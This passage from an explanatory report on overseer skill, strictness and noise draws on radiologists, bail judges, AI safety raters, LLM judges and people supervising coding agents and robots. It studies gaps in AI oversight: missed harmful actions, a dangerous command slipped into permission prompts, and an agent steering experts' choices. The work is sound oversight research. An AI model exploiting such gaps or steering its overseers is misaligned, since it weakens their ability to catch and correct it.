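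These shares are less certain than the basic finding, because they depend on the assumed shape of the signals. The estimates of how radiologists weigh misses against false alarms may also reflect other things. A radiologist who wrongly believes that they read X-rays poorly will lower their cut-off, and the data can't distinguish this from a strong dislike of misses. Skill here includes effort and help from colleagues. On average, the more skilled radiologists were older, read more chest X-rays and spent longer on their reports, although the reports were shorter.

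### Why better skill beats a uniform guideline

A hospital that sees large differences in diagnosis rates may want to give every radiologist the same threshold. Chan and colleagues estimated how much this would help, on a scale where 0 is current practice and 1 is no errors. They counted a missed diagnosis as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary one.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| The same threshold for everyone | −0.002 |
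| A threshold suited to each radiologist's skill | 0.004 |
| Raise the least skilled quarter to the 25th percentile | 0.059 |
| Raise the less skilled half to the median | 0.144 |
| Combine the readings of two radiologists | 0.348 |

Even the best single threshold produced no detectable improvement. Its score has a standard error of 0.015, so it could be slightly helpful or slightly harmful. For every 1,000 real cases of pneumonia, it reduced unnecessary diagnoses from 1,268 to 1,232 but increased misses from 194 to 200. Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other, and most radiologists had already chosen a reasonable trade-off for their level of skill. Raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile of skill reduced both errors, to 1,239 unnecessary diagnoses and 175 misses.

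A uniform rule can make an overseer's work worse. At nine penalty points per miss and one per false alarm, Dan's 31 misses and 278 false alarms total 557 points. If his employer made him stop only 172 actions, as Ben does, his record would look more like Ben's, but he would miss 53 harmful actions and make 125 false alarms, for a total of 602. If he instead had a d′ of 2 and kept his current criterion, he would miss 16 and make 143 false alarms, for a total of 287.

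The comparison favours skill partly because the scale leaves out the cost of training. The figure for two radiologists is an upper limit because it assumes that their errors are independent, and colleagues looking at the same image may well make the same mistake. A uniform threshold would do better if radiologists weighed the consequences very differently from society. If overseers misjudge how serious a harm is, the developer should correct that first, because more skill would not fix it.

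### A stopped action never shows whether it would have done harm

The table for Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan contains numbers that a real log would lack. Someone may notice the harm if an overseer lets a harmful action pass, but if the overseer stops an action, nobody finds out what it would have done. Chan and colleagues likewise could count misses but not false alarms, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, doctors often can't tell whether there was any pneumonia to treat.

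Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can learn whether that person would have returned to court. When overseers are scored, the same problem makes strict ones look better than they are. An overseer who stops every action has no misses and no visible false alarms, and so appears never to make a mistake.

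Cara stopped 96 of 1,000 actions, and 40 of those she let pass turned out to be harmful. Her log doesn't record whether the stopped actions were harmful, so the overall share of harmful actions could be anywhere from 4.0%, if all 96 stops were false alarms, to 13.6%, if all were correct.

Random assignment helps because it gives every overseer roughly the same share of harmful actions. An analyst who knows that share can use subtraction to work out how many of an overseer's stops were correct and how many were false alarms. If 100 of the 1,000 actions Cara reviewed were harmful and she missed 40, she stopped the other 60, so 36 of her 96 stops were false alarms. Chan and colleagues compared radiologists to narrow the share of pneumonia cases to between 1.5% and 7.4%, and their model put it at 5.1%. The finding that radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often also miss more cases holds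 at any value in that range, because it uses only diagnoses and misses.

Similar actions that other overseers allowed may be a poor guide to how the stopped ones would have turned out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the person who decided may have seen something that is not in the data. For example, an overseer who stops one of two identical-looking commands may have known that it would touch a live database. Unlike courts and hospitals, developers of AI agents can sometimes run the stopped action in a copy of the system and see what it does.

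### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges whose position is close to that of an AI overseer. In a large city on the US East Coast, an algorithm scores each arrested person's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. A judge sees the recommendation and can override it. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those whom it would have detained.

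A judge may override the algorithm because they accept a different level of risk or because they disagree about who is risky. The researchers wanted to measure only the second, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how many of those released would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order will match it exactly in this comparison.

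The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues used the most lenient judges to address this, because a judge who releases nearly everyone leaves very few outcomes missing. The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within a given shift, so they all saw similar defendants. For each judge, the researchers plotted the defendants' misconduct rate against the release rate. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% and estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. They repeated the calculation for groups below various risk scores to work out how the algorithm would have done at each release rate.

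Only 17% of defendants stayed in jail until trial, but without this step, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether none, some or all of those defendants would have behaved badly if released.

The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and the other 10% did better. Misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked people at random, though the standard error is 14 percentage points.

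The judges' records are also inconsistent with equal skill. Release rates ran from just over 70% to more than 95%, but misconduct rates did not rise with them, and judges who released similar shares of defendants had quite different misconduct rates. If the judges had differed only in strictness, the more lenient ones would have released riskier people and seen more misconduct among them.

Skill seems to be a lasting feature of a judge. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise. Skill was hard to predict from anything else. Better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as others and had similar experience and politics, but they were less likely to be former police officers.

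The better judges' advantage apparently came from information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), after weaker judges heard that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell over the following work periods, by about 12 percentage points at most. Better judges showed no such drop.

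All this assumes that the judges were trying to prevent misconduct, as the law in that city requires. A judge who pursued a different aim well could look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with different definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each offence by its cost to society, and still found that about nine in ten judges did worse. They also checked whether the weaker judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so the study is better evidence of how many judges add something than of which ones do.

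The result suggests that AI oversight should not treat every override as a correction of the system's mistake. Most of these judges would have made better decisions by leaving the algorithm's ranking alone. But a rule that forbade overrides would also have stopped the few who knew something useful from acting on it, and they can't be identified by how often they overrode the algorithm.

### Do higher scores mean worse violations?

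Many raters of AI outputs give graded scores, and often no later event reveals who was right. Raters may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 2 is another's 4. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of how well a rater's scores follow the severity of a violation. Both require a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe, but neither requires the many-facet Rasch model's assumption that all raters share one underlying scale.

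Monotonic precision area measures whether each higher score means that an item is more likely to be unsafe. Suppose a rater scores items from 0 to 4 and, according to the reference, 5%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of the items at those scores are unsafe. The risk rises with every score. For a second rater, the shares are 5% at score 0 and 50% at each of the other scores. This rater can recognise a possible problem, but an item scored 4 is no more likely to be unsafe than one scored 1. To calculate the measure, an analyst takes every pair of scores and subtracts the highest share at or below the lower score from the share at the higher score. The analyst then adds up the differences and divides the total by its largest possible value, which gives 0.73 for the first rater and 0.30 for the second.

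Weighted recall area is the chance that the rater scores a randomly chosen unsafe item higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties count as failures.

Some measures separate skill from strictness better than others. In a simulation, Mishra and colleagues made raters more lenient by shifting many of their scores downward. Monotonic precision area hardly changed, as one would hope, but weighted recall area fell considerably because more unsafe items now had the same score as safe ones. A lenient rater can therefore look unskilled on weighted recall area. In another simulation, raters gave 0 to most items and random higher scores to the severe ones. Weighted recall area stayed about the same, but monotonic precision area dropped. An analyst using only one measure would miss one of these habits.

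The researchers applied both metrics to ratings of AI-generated images by people from 30 demographic groups, defined by ethnicity, age and gender. They used the most common score within each group, so the results describe groups, not individuals. With expert raters as the reference, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision area, but their weighted recall area was similar to that of other groups. These groups separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as the others did, but their higher scores tracked the experts' judgements less closely.

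When the same ratings were compared with those of the rest of the crowd, groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines covered harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd as a whole tended to overlook. If so, these raters scored badly because they noticed harms that the majority missed.

The same thing happened in a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. Raters aged 18 to 24 followed the crowd's view of severity most closely, while groups for whom religion was important had a lower monotonic precision area. The youngest raters may have known the slang best, because people their age were the most active on the websites the comments came from.

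Results also depended on the kind of violation, which a single skill score would not show. Measured against the experts, Latinx raters had the lowest monotonic precision area of the five ethnic groups on sexual images, at 0.34, but the second highest on images that showed bias, at 0.21. All five groups did worse on bias, which is harder to judge objectively.

Both measures reflect agreement with a chosen reference, so a low value can mean careless rating, an unusual use of the scale or a different view of harm. Mishra and colleagues recommend looking at the disputed items to find out which, and warn against using low values to exclude a group. Giving less weight to less skilled overseers carries a similar risk, because whoever chooses the reference also decides who counts as skilled.

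## How much disagreement comes from strictness, personal patterns and chance

When two overseers react differently to the same action, one may be stricter. One may also have a personal pattern, a stable tendency to be harder or easier on certain kinds of case. Or one may have reacted on a whim and would decide differently next week. A developer who knows how strict an overseer is can adjust for it, but can only average out whims by collecting more judgements.

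Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each mark three things the agent did, from 0 (fine) to 10 (terrible).

| | Overwrites a colleague's notes | Emails a client without asking | Rewords a sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Cara | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Ana's marks average one point above the group's and Cara's average one point below, which measures their general strictness. If the overseers differed only in this, Ana would give each action one point more than its average, or 8, 6 and 4. Ana's actual marks are 8, 5 and 5, which differ from these by 0, −1 and +1. So Ana is harder on the reworded sentence, and easier on the email, than we would expect from general strictness alone.

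One round of marks can't show whether those differences are personal patterns or chance. If Ana marks the same actions a month later and gives the reworded sentence another 5, she probably does care about wording. If she gives it a 4, the first mark was probably a passing reaction.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, applies this reasoning to a whole set of marks. It expresses each source of disagreement as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because variances from separate sources add up. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the same division, calling differences in general strictness "level noise", personal patterns "stable pattern noise" and changes from one occasion to the next "occasion noise". They treat bias, an error that everyone shares, as a separate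 problem. If Ana, Ben and Cara all underrate the danger of emailing a client, analysing their disagreements won't reveal the error.

### How many overseers a comparison needs

Suppose the badness of the actions has a variance of 1, the general strictness of the overseers has a variance of 0.5, and personal patterns and chance together have a variance of 1. If a developer averages the marks of n overseers, the reliability of those averages is the share of their variance that comes from the actions.

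If the same overseers judge every action, a strict overseer raises all the marks equally, and strictness cancels out of any comparison. Only the remainder causes errors, and averaging over n overseers divides its variance by n:

reliability = 1 / (1 + 1/n)

If each action has its own overseers, one action may draw a strict group and another a lenient one. Strictness then counts as error too:

reliability = 1 / (1 + (0.5 + 1)/n)

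| | One overseer | Four overseers |
|---|---|---|
| The same overseers judge every action | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Different overseers judge each action | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The second formula also applies when a developer compares an average with a fixed limit, such as withdrawing any agent whose average mark exceeds 5. A strict group can push every agent over that limit, even if the same people judge every agent.

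Asking one overseer four times helps less than asking four overseers once each. Suppose 0.6 of the remainder comes from personal patterns and 0.4 from chance. Four marks from one person reduce the chance part to 0.1 but do not reduce the personal part, so the reliability for comparing actions is 1 / (1 + 0.6 + 0.1), or 0.59. Even an unlimited number of marks from that person would raise it only to 0.63.

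### A measured split among AI raters

Fully separating the effects of strictness, personal patterns and chance requires every rater to judge every case more than once. This is rarely practical with people, but AI models can do it cheaply. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models each mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

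| Source | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement about the same essay |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 60% | |
| General strictness of the model | 17% | 42% |
| Personal patterns of the model | 15% | 39% |
| Repeating the same request | 8% | 19% |

The last column shows each source's share of the variance, excluding variance between essays. General strictness was the largest source of disagreement, but personal patterns were nearly as large. A perfect adjustment for strictness would therefore have left more than half of the disagreement.

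The share of disagreement that comes from chance depends partly on the models' temperature setting. Sunkavalli ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to their output. This randomness accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks, depending on the model. Removing it barely affected strictness, and no model's average moved by more than 9 points.

These variances give a reliability of 0.72 for comparing essays that one model has marked once. Three marks from the same model would raise it to 0.77, and one mark from each of three models would raise it to 0.89. But reliable marks can still be wrong. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best model's marks were further from a trained human's marks than a second trained human's were.

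On the Brazilian essays, the models' averages spanned 219 points, from 30 above the human scores for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 189 below for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the English essays, the average marks of the two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the AI models' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Measured by standard deviation, which doesn't automatically grow with the number of raters, the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large as the humans', though those two raters may have been unusually close. On the Brazilian essays, the 12 models spanned 2.72 units of log-odds, less than the 4.26 among the TestDaF writing raters, although such ranges are only roughly comparable.

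A rater's general strictness is an average over the cases in a sample, so it can change with the sample. Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest of the 12 models on the Brazilian essays, but only the sixth strictest of 11 on the English ones. On the English essays it was slightly more lenient than Llama 3.3, the only model that had scored the Brazilian essays more generously than humans did. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions, the order of the models also changed considerably on the English essays, but rewording made little difference on the Brazilian ones. An analyst who had seen only the Brazilian essays would have called Sonnet 4.6 a strict rater, although part of that strictness was specific to that exam and its instructions.

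### Why agreement statistics mislead

Developers often check overseers by measuring how much they agree. A common measure for yes-or-no decisions is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept their own stopping rate:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

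Suppose one overseer stops 50 of 100 actions and another stops 10, all of them among the first one's 50. They agree on the 10 actions that both stop and the 50 that both allow, so the observed agreement is 60%. By chance, both would stop an action 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the time and both would allow it 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time, so the expected agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore only (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

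Yet the two overseers never contradict each other about which actions are worse. They could rank all 100 actions identically and differ only in how bad an action must be before they stop it. With stopping rates of 50% and 10%, their kappa cannot exceed 0.2.

Two other overseers each stop 10 of the 100 actions, but only 5 of those are the same. They agree on 90 actions, chance agreement is 82%, and kappa is 0.44. They disagree about 10 of the 15 actions that at least one of them stops, yet their kappa is more than twice that of the pair who differ only in strictness. A developer who kept the pair with the higher kappa would therefore keep the overseers who disagree about what is bad.

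Kappa also depends on what share of the agent's actions are harmful. Suppose two overseers each stop 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones, and make their errors independently. If half the actions are harmful, their kappa is 0.46. If only 5% are harmful, it drops to 0.14, even though the overseers are just as skilled and strict and still agree on 73% of actions. So kappas from two agents, or from the same agent before and after an update, aren't directly comparable.

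Correlation has the opposite weakness. It measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together but ignores any constant gap between them. All 12 of Sunkavalli's models had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53, but Sonnet's marks were on average 149 points lower. A school choosing between them on correlation would see no difference, even though many students could pass under one and fail under the other.

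Overseers may also agree because the agent has influenced them all. In a trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical analysis with a coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Suppose two analysts choose between two options, and each independently follows the agent 86% of the time. They will agree 76% of the time if their agents favour the same option, but 24% if their agents favour different ones. High agreement among people who use the same agent is therefore weak evidence that they would have reached the same view on their own.

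Two groups can agree about average quality and still find different cases hard to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared eight human raters with 17 AI models on 1,600 news summaries. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model to each group separately and measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion lay from the Rasch model's predictions. A large gap means that raters reacted to the summary in ways that its overall quality, the criterion and their strictness don't explain.

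The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but the gaps correlated at only 0.15. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert humans and the seven largest AI models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for the gaps. The correlation for the gaps is probably low partly because of noise, since a gap averaged over three people is a rough measure.

But noise doesn't explain the differences between criteria. The researchers called a case hard if its gap was above the median for its group. On factual consistency with the article, 75% of cases were hard for the AI models and 51% for the humans. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. People who check AI raters may therefore find the most to correct on factual consistency, even where the AI models and humans agree well overall.

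### Personal patterns in nine AI raters of hate speech

All nine AI models in Sachdeva and Boudol's main comparison flagged hateful comments more readily than the median human rater, but further tests show that a single strictness score describes them poorly.

Each model answered ten questions about every comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for mass killing. To find personal patterns, the researchers added a term to the many-facet formula for each model-question pair. A term of zero means the model is as strict on that question as it is in general.

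Of the 90 terms, 30 differed significantly from zero. All nine models were especially likely to answer yes when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech. They were generally less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people, called for violence or called for genocide. For example, 65% of human raters said that a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising, compared with 22% of the AI raters. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the severe questions literally but apply the label "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group. Whether an AI rater looks strict therefore depends heavily on which question a developer asks.

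The same method tested whether the models judged comments differently depending on which group the comments targeted. Of the 126 terms, one for each pairing of nine models and 14 groups, 82 were significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The more capable models generally flagged comments about Black people less readily than expected, while the less capable ones flagged them more readily.

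Chance can't explain so many significant results, since even at a lenient 10% level it would produce only about 9 of the 90 and 13 of the 126. But the second test used up to 5,990 comments, enough to make small effects significant, so the count doesn't show how large the patterns are. Some of the patterns may also come from the human raters. The researchers used human ratings to measure how hateful each comment was, so if people tended to overlook hostility toward Muslims, a model that noticed it would appear biased.

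Reversing the first eight questions, so that the one about mass killing came first instead of eighth, also made most models more lenient. The change was significant only for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the odds of giving the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84. That is a shift of 0.61 in log-odds, more than half the distance between the strictest and most lenient of the nine models. A developer who gave two AI raters differently ordered forms could easily mistake the effect of the order for a difference in strictness.

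None of this would be obvious from how well the models agreed with each other. On nine of the ten questions, they agreed more closely than the human raters did. For the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement for any number of raters that works much like kappa, was 0.76. Yet the five-point answer scale for that question was not working properly. Each step up the scale should require a more hateful comment than the step before, but the required levels were out of order for violence, as they were for dehumanisation and genocide. When that happens, certain middle answers are not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness, so raters tend to skip them, and raters who all skip the same answers still agree with each other.

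### Drift during a session

An overseer's threshold can drift over time. An analyst who doesn't allow for this will mistake drift for chance or, when the cases also change over time, for a personal pattern. Suppose Ben grows more lenient during the afternoon and mostly reviews database commands then. In the log, he will look lenient about database commands.

Two other changes within a session are easy to confuse with drift. One is a reaction to the previous case, and the other is a change in how well the rater tells cases apart. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, estimate both, although their model leaves out a steady rise or fall in the threshold itself. Applied to an overseer, their term for the previous case amounts to

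threshold now = usual threshold + ρ × badness of the previous action

Here ρ is specific to the overseer. The model also allows random variation around this value.

Suppose Ben, whose usual threshold is 0, has a ρ of 0.3. After an action with a badness of 3, his threshold rises to 0.9, and his chance of stopping action X (badness 1) falls from 73% to 52%. After a harmless action with a badness of −3, that chance is 87%. If the cases arrive in random order, these reactions look like chance, but if X always follows something terrible, they make X look milder than it is. With a negative ρ, a bad action would instead make Ben stricter with the next one.

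Mignemi and colleagues fitted the model to ratings by 100 people who each smelled ten odours. Raters got better at telling odours apart as they went on. The slope of their ratings was about 0.86 times its baseline at the first odour and peaked at about 1.10 times around the eighth or ninth. The evidence for reactions to the previous odour was weak. Some individual estimates of ρ were above 1 or below −1, but their intervals included zero.

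Order mattered much less than reactions to particular odours. The researchers compared models by their expected predictive accuracy. Adding terms for how each odour fared on each question and with each rater improved the score by about 1,500 points, while adding the two order effects improved it by a further 14. The 1,500 points include the effects of odour features that affected all raters, as well as personal patterns. Each rater smelled each odour only once, so a lasting dislike and a passing one would look the same. Ten odours are also too few to show the fatigue that might set in after hundreds of decisions.

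### When a new version changes an AI rater's threshold

An AI rater's threshold can change when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and strictness changed in all five.

| Change of version | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
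| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes had no consistent direction, even within one family. Sonnet first became more generous and then much stricter. If a log listed both newer versions as "Sonnet", essays of unchanged quality would appear to get 133 points worse on the day of the switch. The study can't separate changes in the models from changes in the service that ran them, but a developer who uses such a service is affected by both.

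Sunkavalli predicted that new versions would change strictness without affecting agreement with human scores. This was wrong, because weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more heavily, changed in four of the five cases. Measures of agreement can therefore detect a change in a rater, but not always, and the choice of measure matters. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, for example, weighted kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25 while the correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.53.

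A more direct check is to have both versions mark the same essays and compare their average marks. With 20 essays, this check detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change reliably required about 100 essays.

### How experience changes the supervision of coding agents

Human overseers change as they gain experience, but it is harder to establish what has changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

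Experienced users look more lenient than new users by their approval rate but stricter by their interruption rate. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, neither rate measures a user's threshold for intervening, because both change with how the user supervises.

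Other explanations also fit. Users interrupted more often on complex tasks, and experienced users may bring more of these tasks. People who reach 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten. Many interruptions weren't objections. When a language model sorted the reasons for interrupting, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% were because the user had enough help to continue alone.

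Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent's improvement may explain the whole drop, but staff may also have become less strict. Separating the two would require showing the same people some of the August actions again in December.

In sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected independently, users interrupted Claude Code at a similar rate, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they divided the coding between themselves and the agent. These data can't confirm that users interrupt more as they gain experience.

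A controlled study comes closer to measuring change within a session. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline doesn't show that any tester's threshold for intervening rose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click all along. The published results also omit how often testers rejected safe commands at each stage. Without those rates, an analyst can't tell whether testers had become more tolerant of danger or had stopped reading. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing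 most prompts with an automatic check, but it is hard to see how that motive could explain a rejection rate as low as 13.6% for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

### Habits that need a graded scale

Some well-known rating habits can't occur when an overseer can only stop or allow an action. For example, raters can avoid extreme scores only if the scale has scores in between. The disordered steps in the hate speech ratings also require at least three possible answers.

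The halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the marks for separate criteria, can occur only when the same action gets several marks. Sunkavalli found signs of it when AI models marked all five criteria for an essay in one request. Asking for each criterion separately roughly halved the unexplained correlation between the marks, from 0.31 to 0.16. The models and trained humans showed no difference in the effect when both marked the same essays on the same criteria, although a first comparison had suggested that the models might be more prone to it.

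When a developer converts graded marks into stops, these habits can create false differences in strictness. Suppose Ben gives every action between 4 and 6 out of 10. If the developer counts marks of 8 or more as stops, Ben stops nothing and looks extremely lenient, but with a cut-off of 3 he stops everything and looks extremely strict.

Strictness, personal patterns, drift and reactions to the previous case can all affect stop-or-allow decisions, but chance is more prominent there. Ben stops action X 73% of the time, so if he sees it twice, he will decide differently the second time in 39% of cases, even if his standards don't change. A single surprising decision is therefore very weak evidence of a personal pattern. To find one, a developer has to show Ben several actions of the same kind and check whether his decisions keep departing from his usual threshold in the same direction.

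## What it means when an overseer does not step in

Most entries in an intervention log are actions that nobody stopped. In the threshold formula, each one is weak evidence that the action was mild. Ben lets action X pass 27% of the time, so seeing him allow it once makes X look only somewhat milder. Many training methods go further and treat every allowed action as good enough to repeat.

That conclusion depends on four premises:

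1. The overseer was watching.
2. If there was a problem, the overseer saw it.
3. The overseer could have acted in time.
4. The overseer held back because the action was below their threshold.

### How each premise can fail

An overseer who does not step in may not have been watching. When a coding agent runs without permission prompts, for example, nobody judges its actions before it takes them. Attention also tends to fall as a system gets better. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) points out that people who have come to trust a robot may leave it to recover from small mistakes by itself. So as overseers step in less often, their inaction may become weaker evidence that the system acted well.

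An attentive overseer can still miss a problem. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and asked them to redirect it when it needed help. Late in one recording, the robot reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The robot had not got stuck, so little drew attention to the mistake.

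Overseers may also see a problem too late. When Zhu and colleagues had people supervise simulated cars, some took control but could no longer prevent a crash. Their logs show every action before the takeover as allowed.

Finally, an overseer may judge an action to be terrible and deliberately let it continue. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) includes a written protocol for the person supervising a robot in training. If the robot deviates severely, for example by heading away from its target bin, the operator must let it explore until the attempt times out. But if it deviates severely twice at the same place, the operator steps in early on the next attempt. A developer who added these logs to a pool without knowing the protocol would count some of the robot's worst behaviour as approved.

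Even small chances that an overseer fails to notice or react make it much less safe to infer that an action he allowed was acceptable. Suppose one action in ten has a badness of 3 and the rest have a badness of −3. Ben stops 95% of the bad actions he judges, so an action he has judged and allowed has about a 0.6% chance of being bad. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that he is watching, a 90% chance that he then takes in what the agent did, and a 90% chance that he is then quick enough to stop it. All three conditions hold for only 73% of actions, and the chance that an allowed action is bad rises to 3.4%.

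Repeated inaction isn't necessarily stronger evidence that an overseer approves. If Ben has left the room, a hundred allowed actions are no better evidence than one. A deliberate stop is usually more informative, because it shows that Ben was watching and wanted something to change.

### Some people use silence to mean "wrong"

Silence is more ambiguous when people can praise a system as well as object to it. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* notes that some trainers give no feedback when an action is right, while others give none when it is wrong. Trainers can also be inactive, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), and their habits can depend on the instructions they receive and whether they have trained pets.

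Suppose half of an agent's actions are right. One trainer praises 80% of the right actions and criticises 10% of the wrong ones. This trainer says nothing after 20% of the right actions and 90% of the wrong ones, so an action followed by silence has an 82% chance of being wrong. Another trainer criticises 80% of the wrong actions and praises 10% of the right ones, so an action followed by silence has an 82% chance of being right. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) therefore object to algorithms that assume everyone gives feedback in the same way.

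The meaning of one person's silence can also change over time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a sensible strategy in which a trainer saves effort by praising a good action less and less as the agent adopts it. If an algorithm treats praise as a reward, the reward for that action would disappear just when the agent had learned it.

### Expert Intervention Learning

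An overseer who can only take over can't give praise, so it is more natural to read inaction as approval. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) bases a training method on this reading. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced it in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) and extended it in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). They assume that an expert leaves the robot alone while the expert considers its behaviour good enough, and takes over as soon as it no longer is.

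The robot learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. A higher score means a worse action, so the robot always chooses the action with the lowest score. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The robot drives until the expert takes over, recovers the car and hands back control.
2. The software sorts the record into allowed actions, bad actions and corrections. The bad actions are the robot's last 15 steps before the takeover, about 3 metres of driving.
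3. The software adjusts the scores to satisfy three conditions as closely as possible. Allowed actions should score at or below a boundary B, bad actions should score above B, and the expert's correction should score lower than any alternative in the same situation.
4. The robot drives again with the new scores, and the next round uses all the data so far.

The adjustment works through penalties. An allowed action that scores 2 above B adds a penalty of 2, and a bad action that scores 1 below B adds a penalty of 1. A correction adds a penalty for each alternative that scores lower than the correction, equal to the difference between their scores.

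EIL doesn't treat all inaction as approval, since the expert allowed those last 15 steps too. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 because the car plans that many steps ahead and typically gets into trouble after following a bad plan for about that long. In their setting, 15 steps is much longer than the expert's reaction time.

A method that copies only corrections can fail. Suppose a car can turn left into trouble or right to safety, and whenever it turns left, the expert takes over and demonstrates a recovery. The car can copy the recovery perfectly and still keep turning left forever, because the corrections contain nothing about the earlier choice. EIL marks the left turn as bad, so its training favors turning right.

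### What the driving experiments found

Spencer and colleagues compared EIL with HG-DAgger, which learns only from what the expert does during takeovers, and with behaviour cloning, which copies full demonstrations. A person supervised a physical one-tenth-scale car as it learned to take a sharp right turn.

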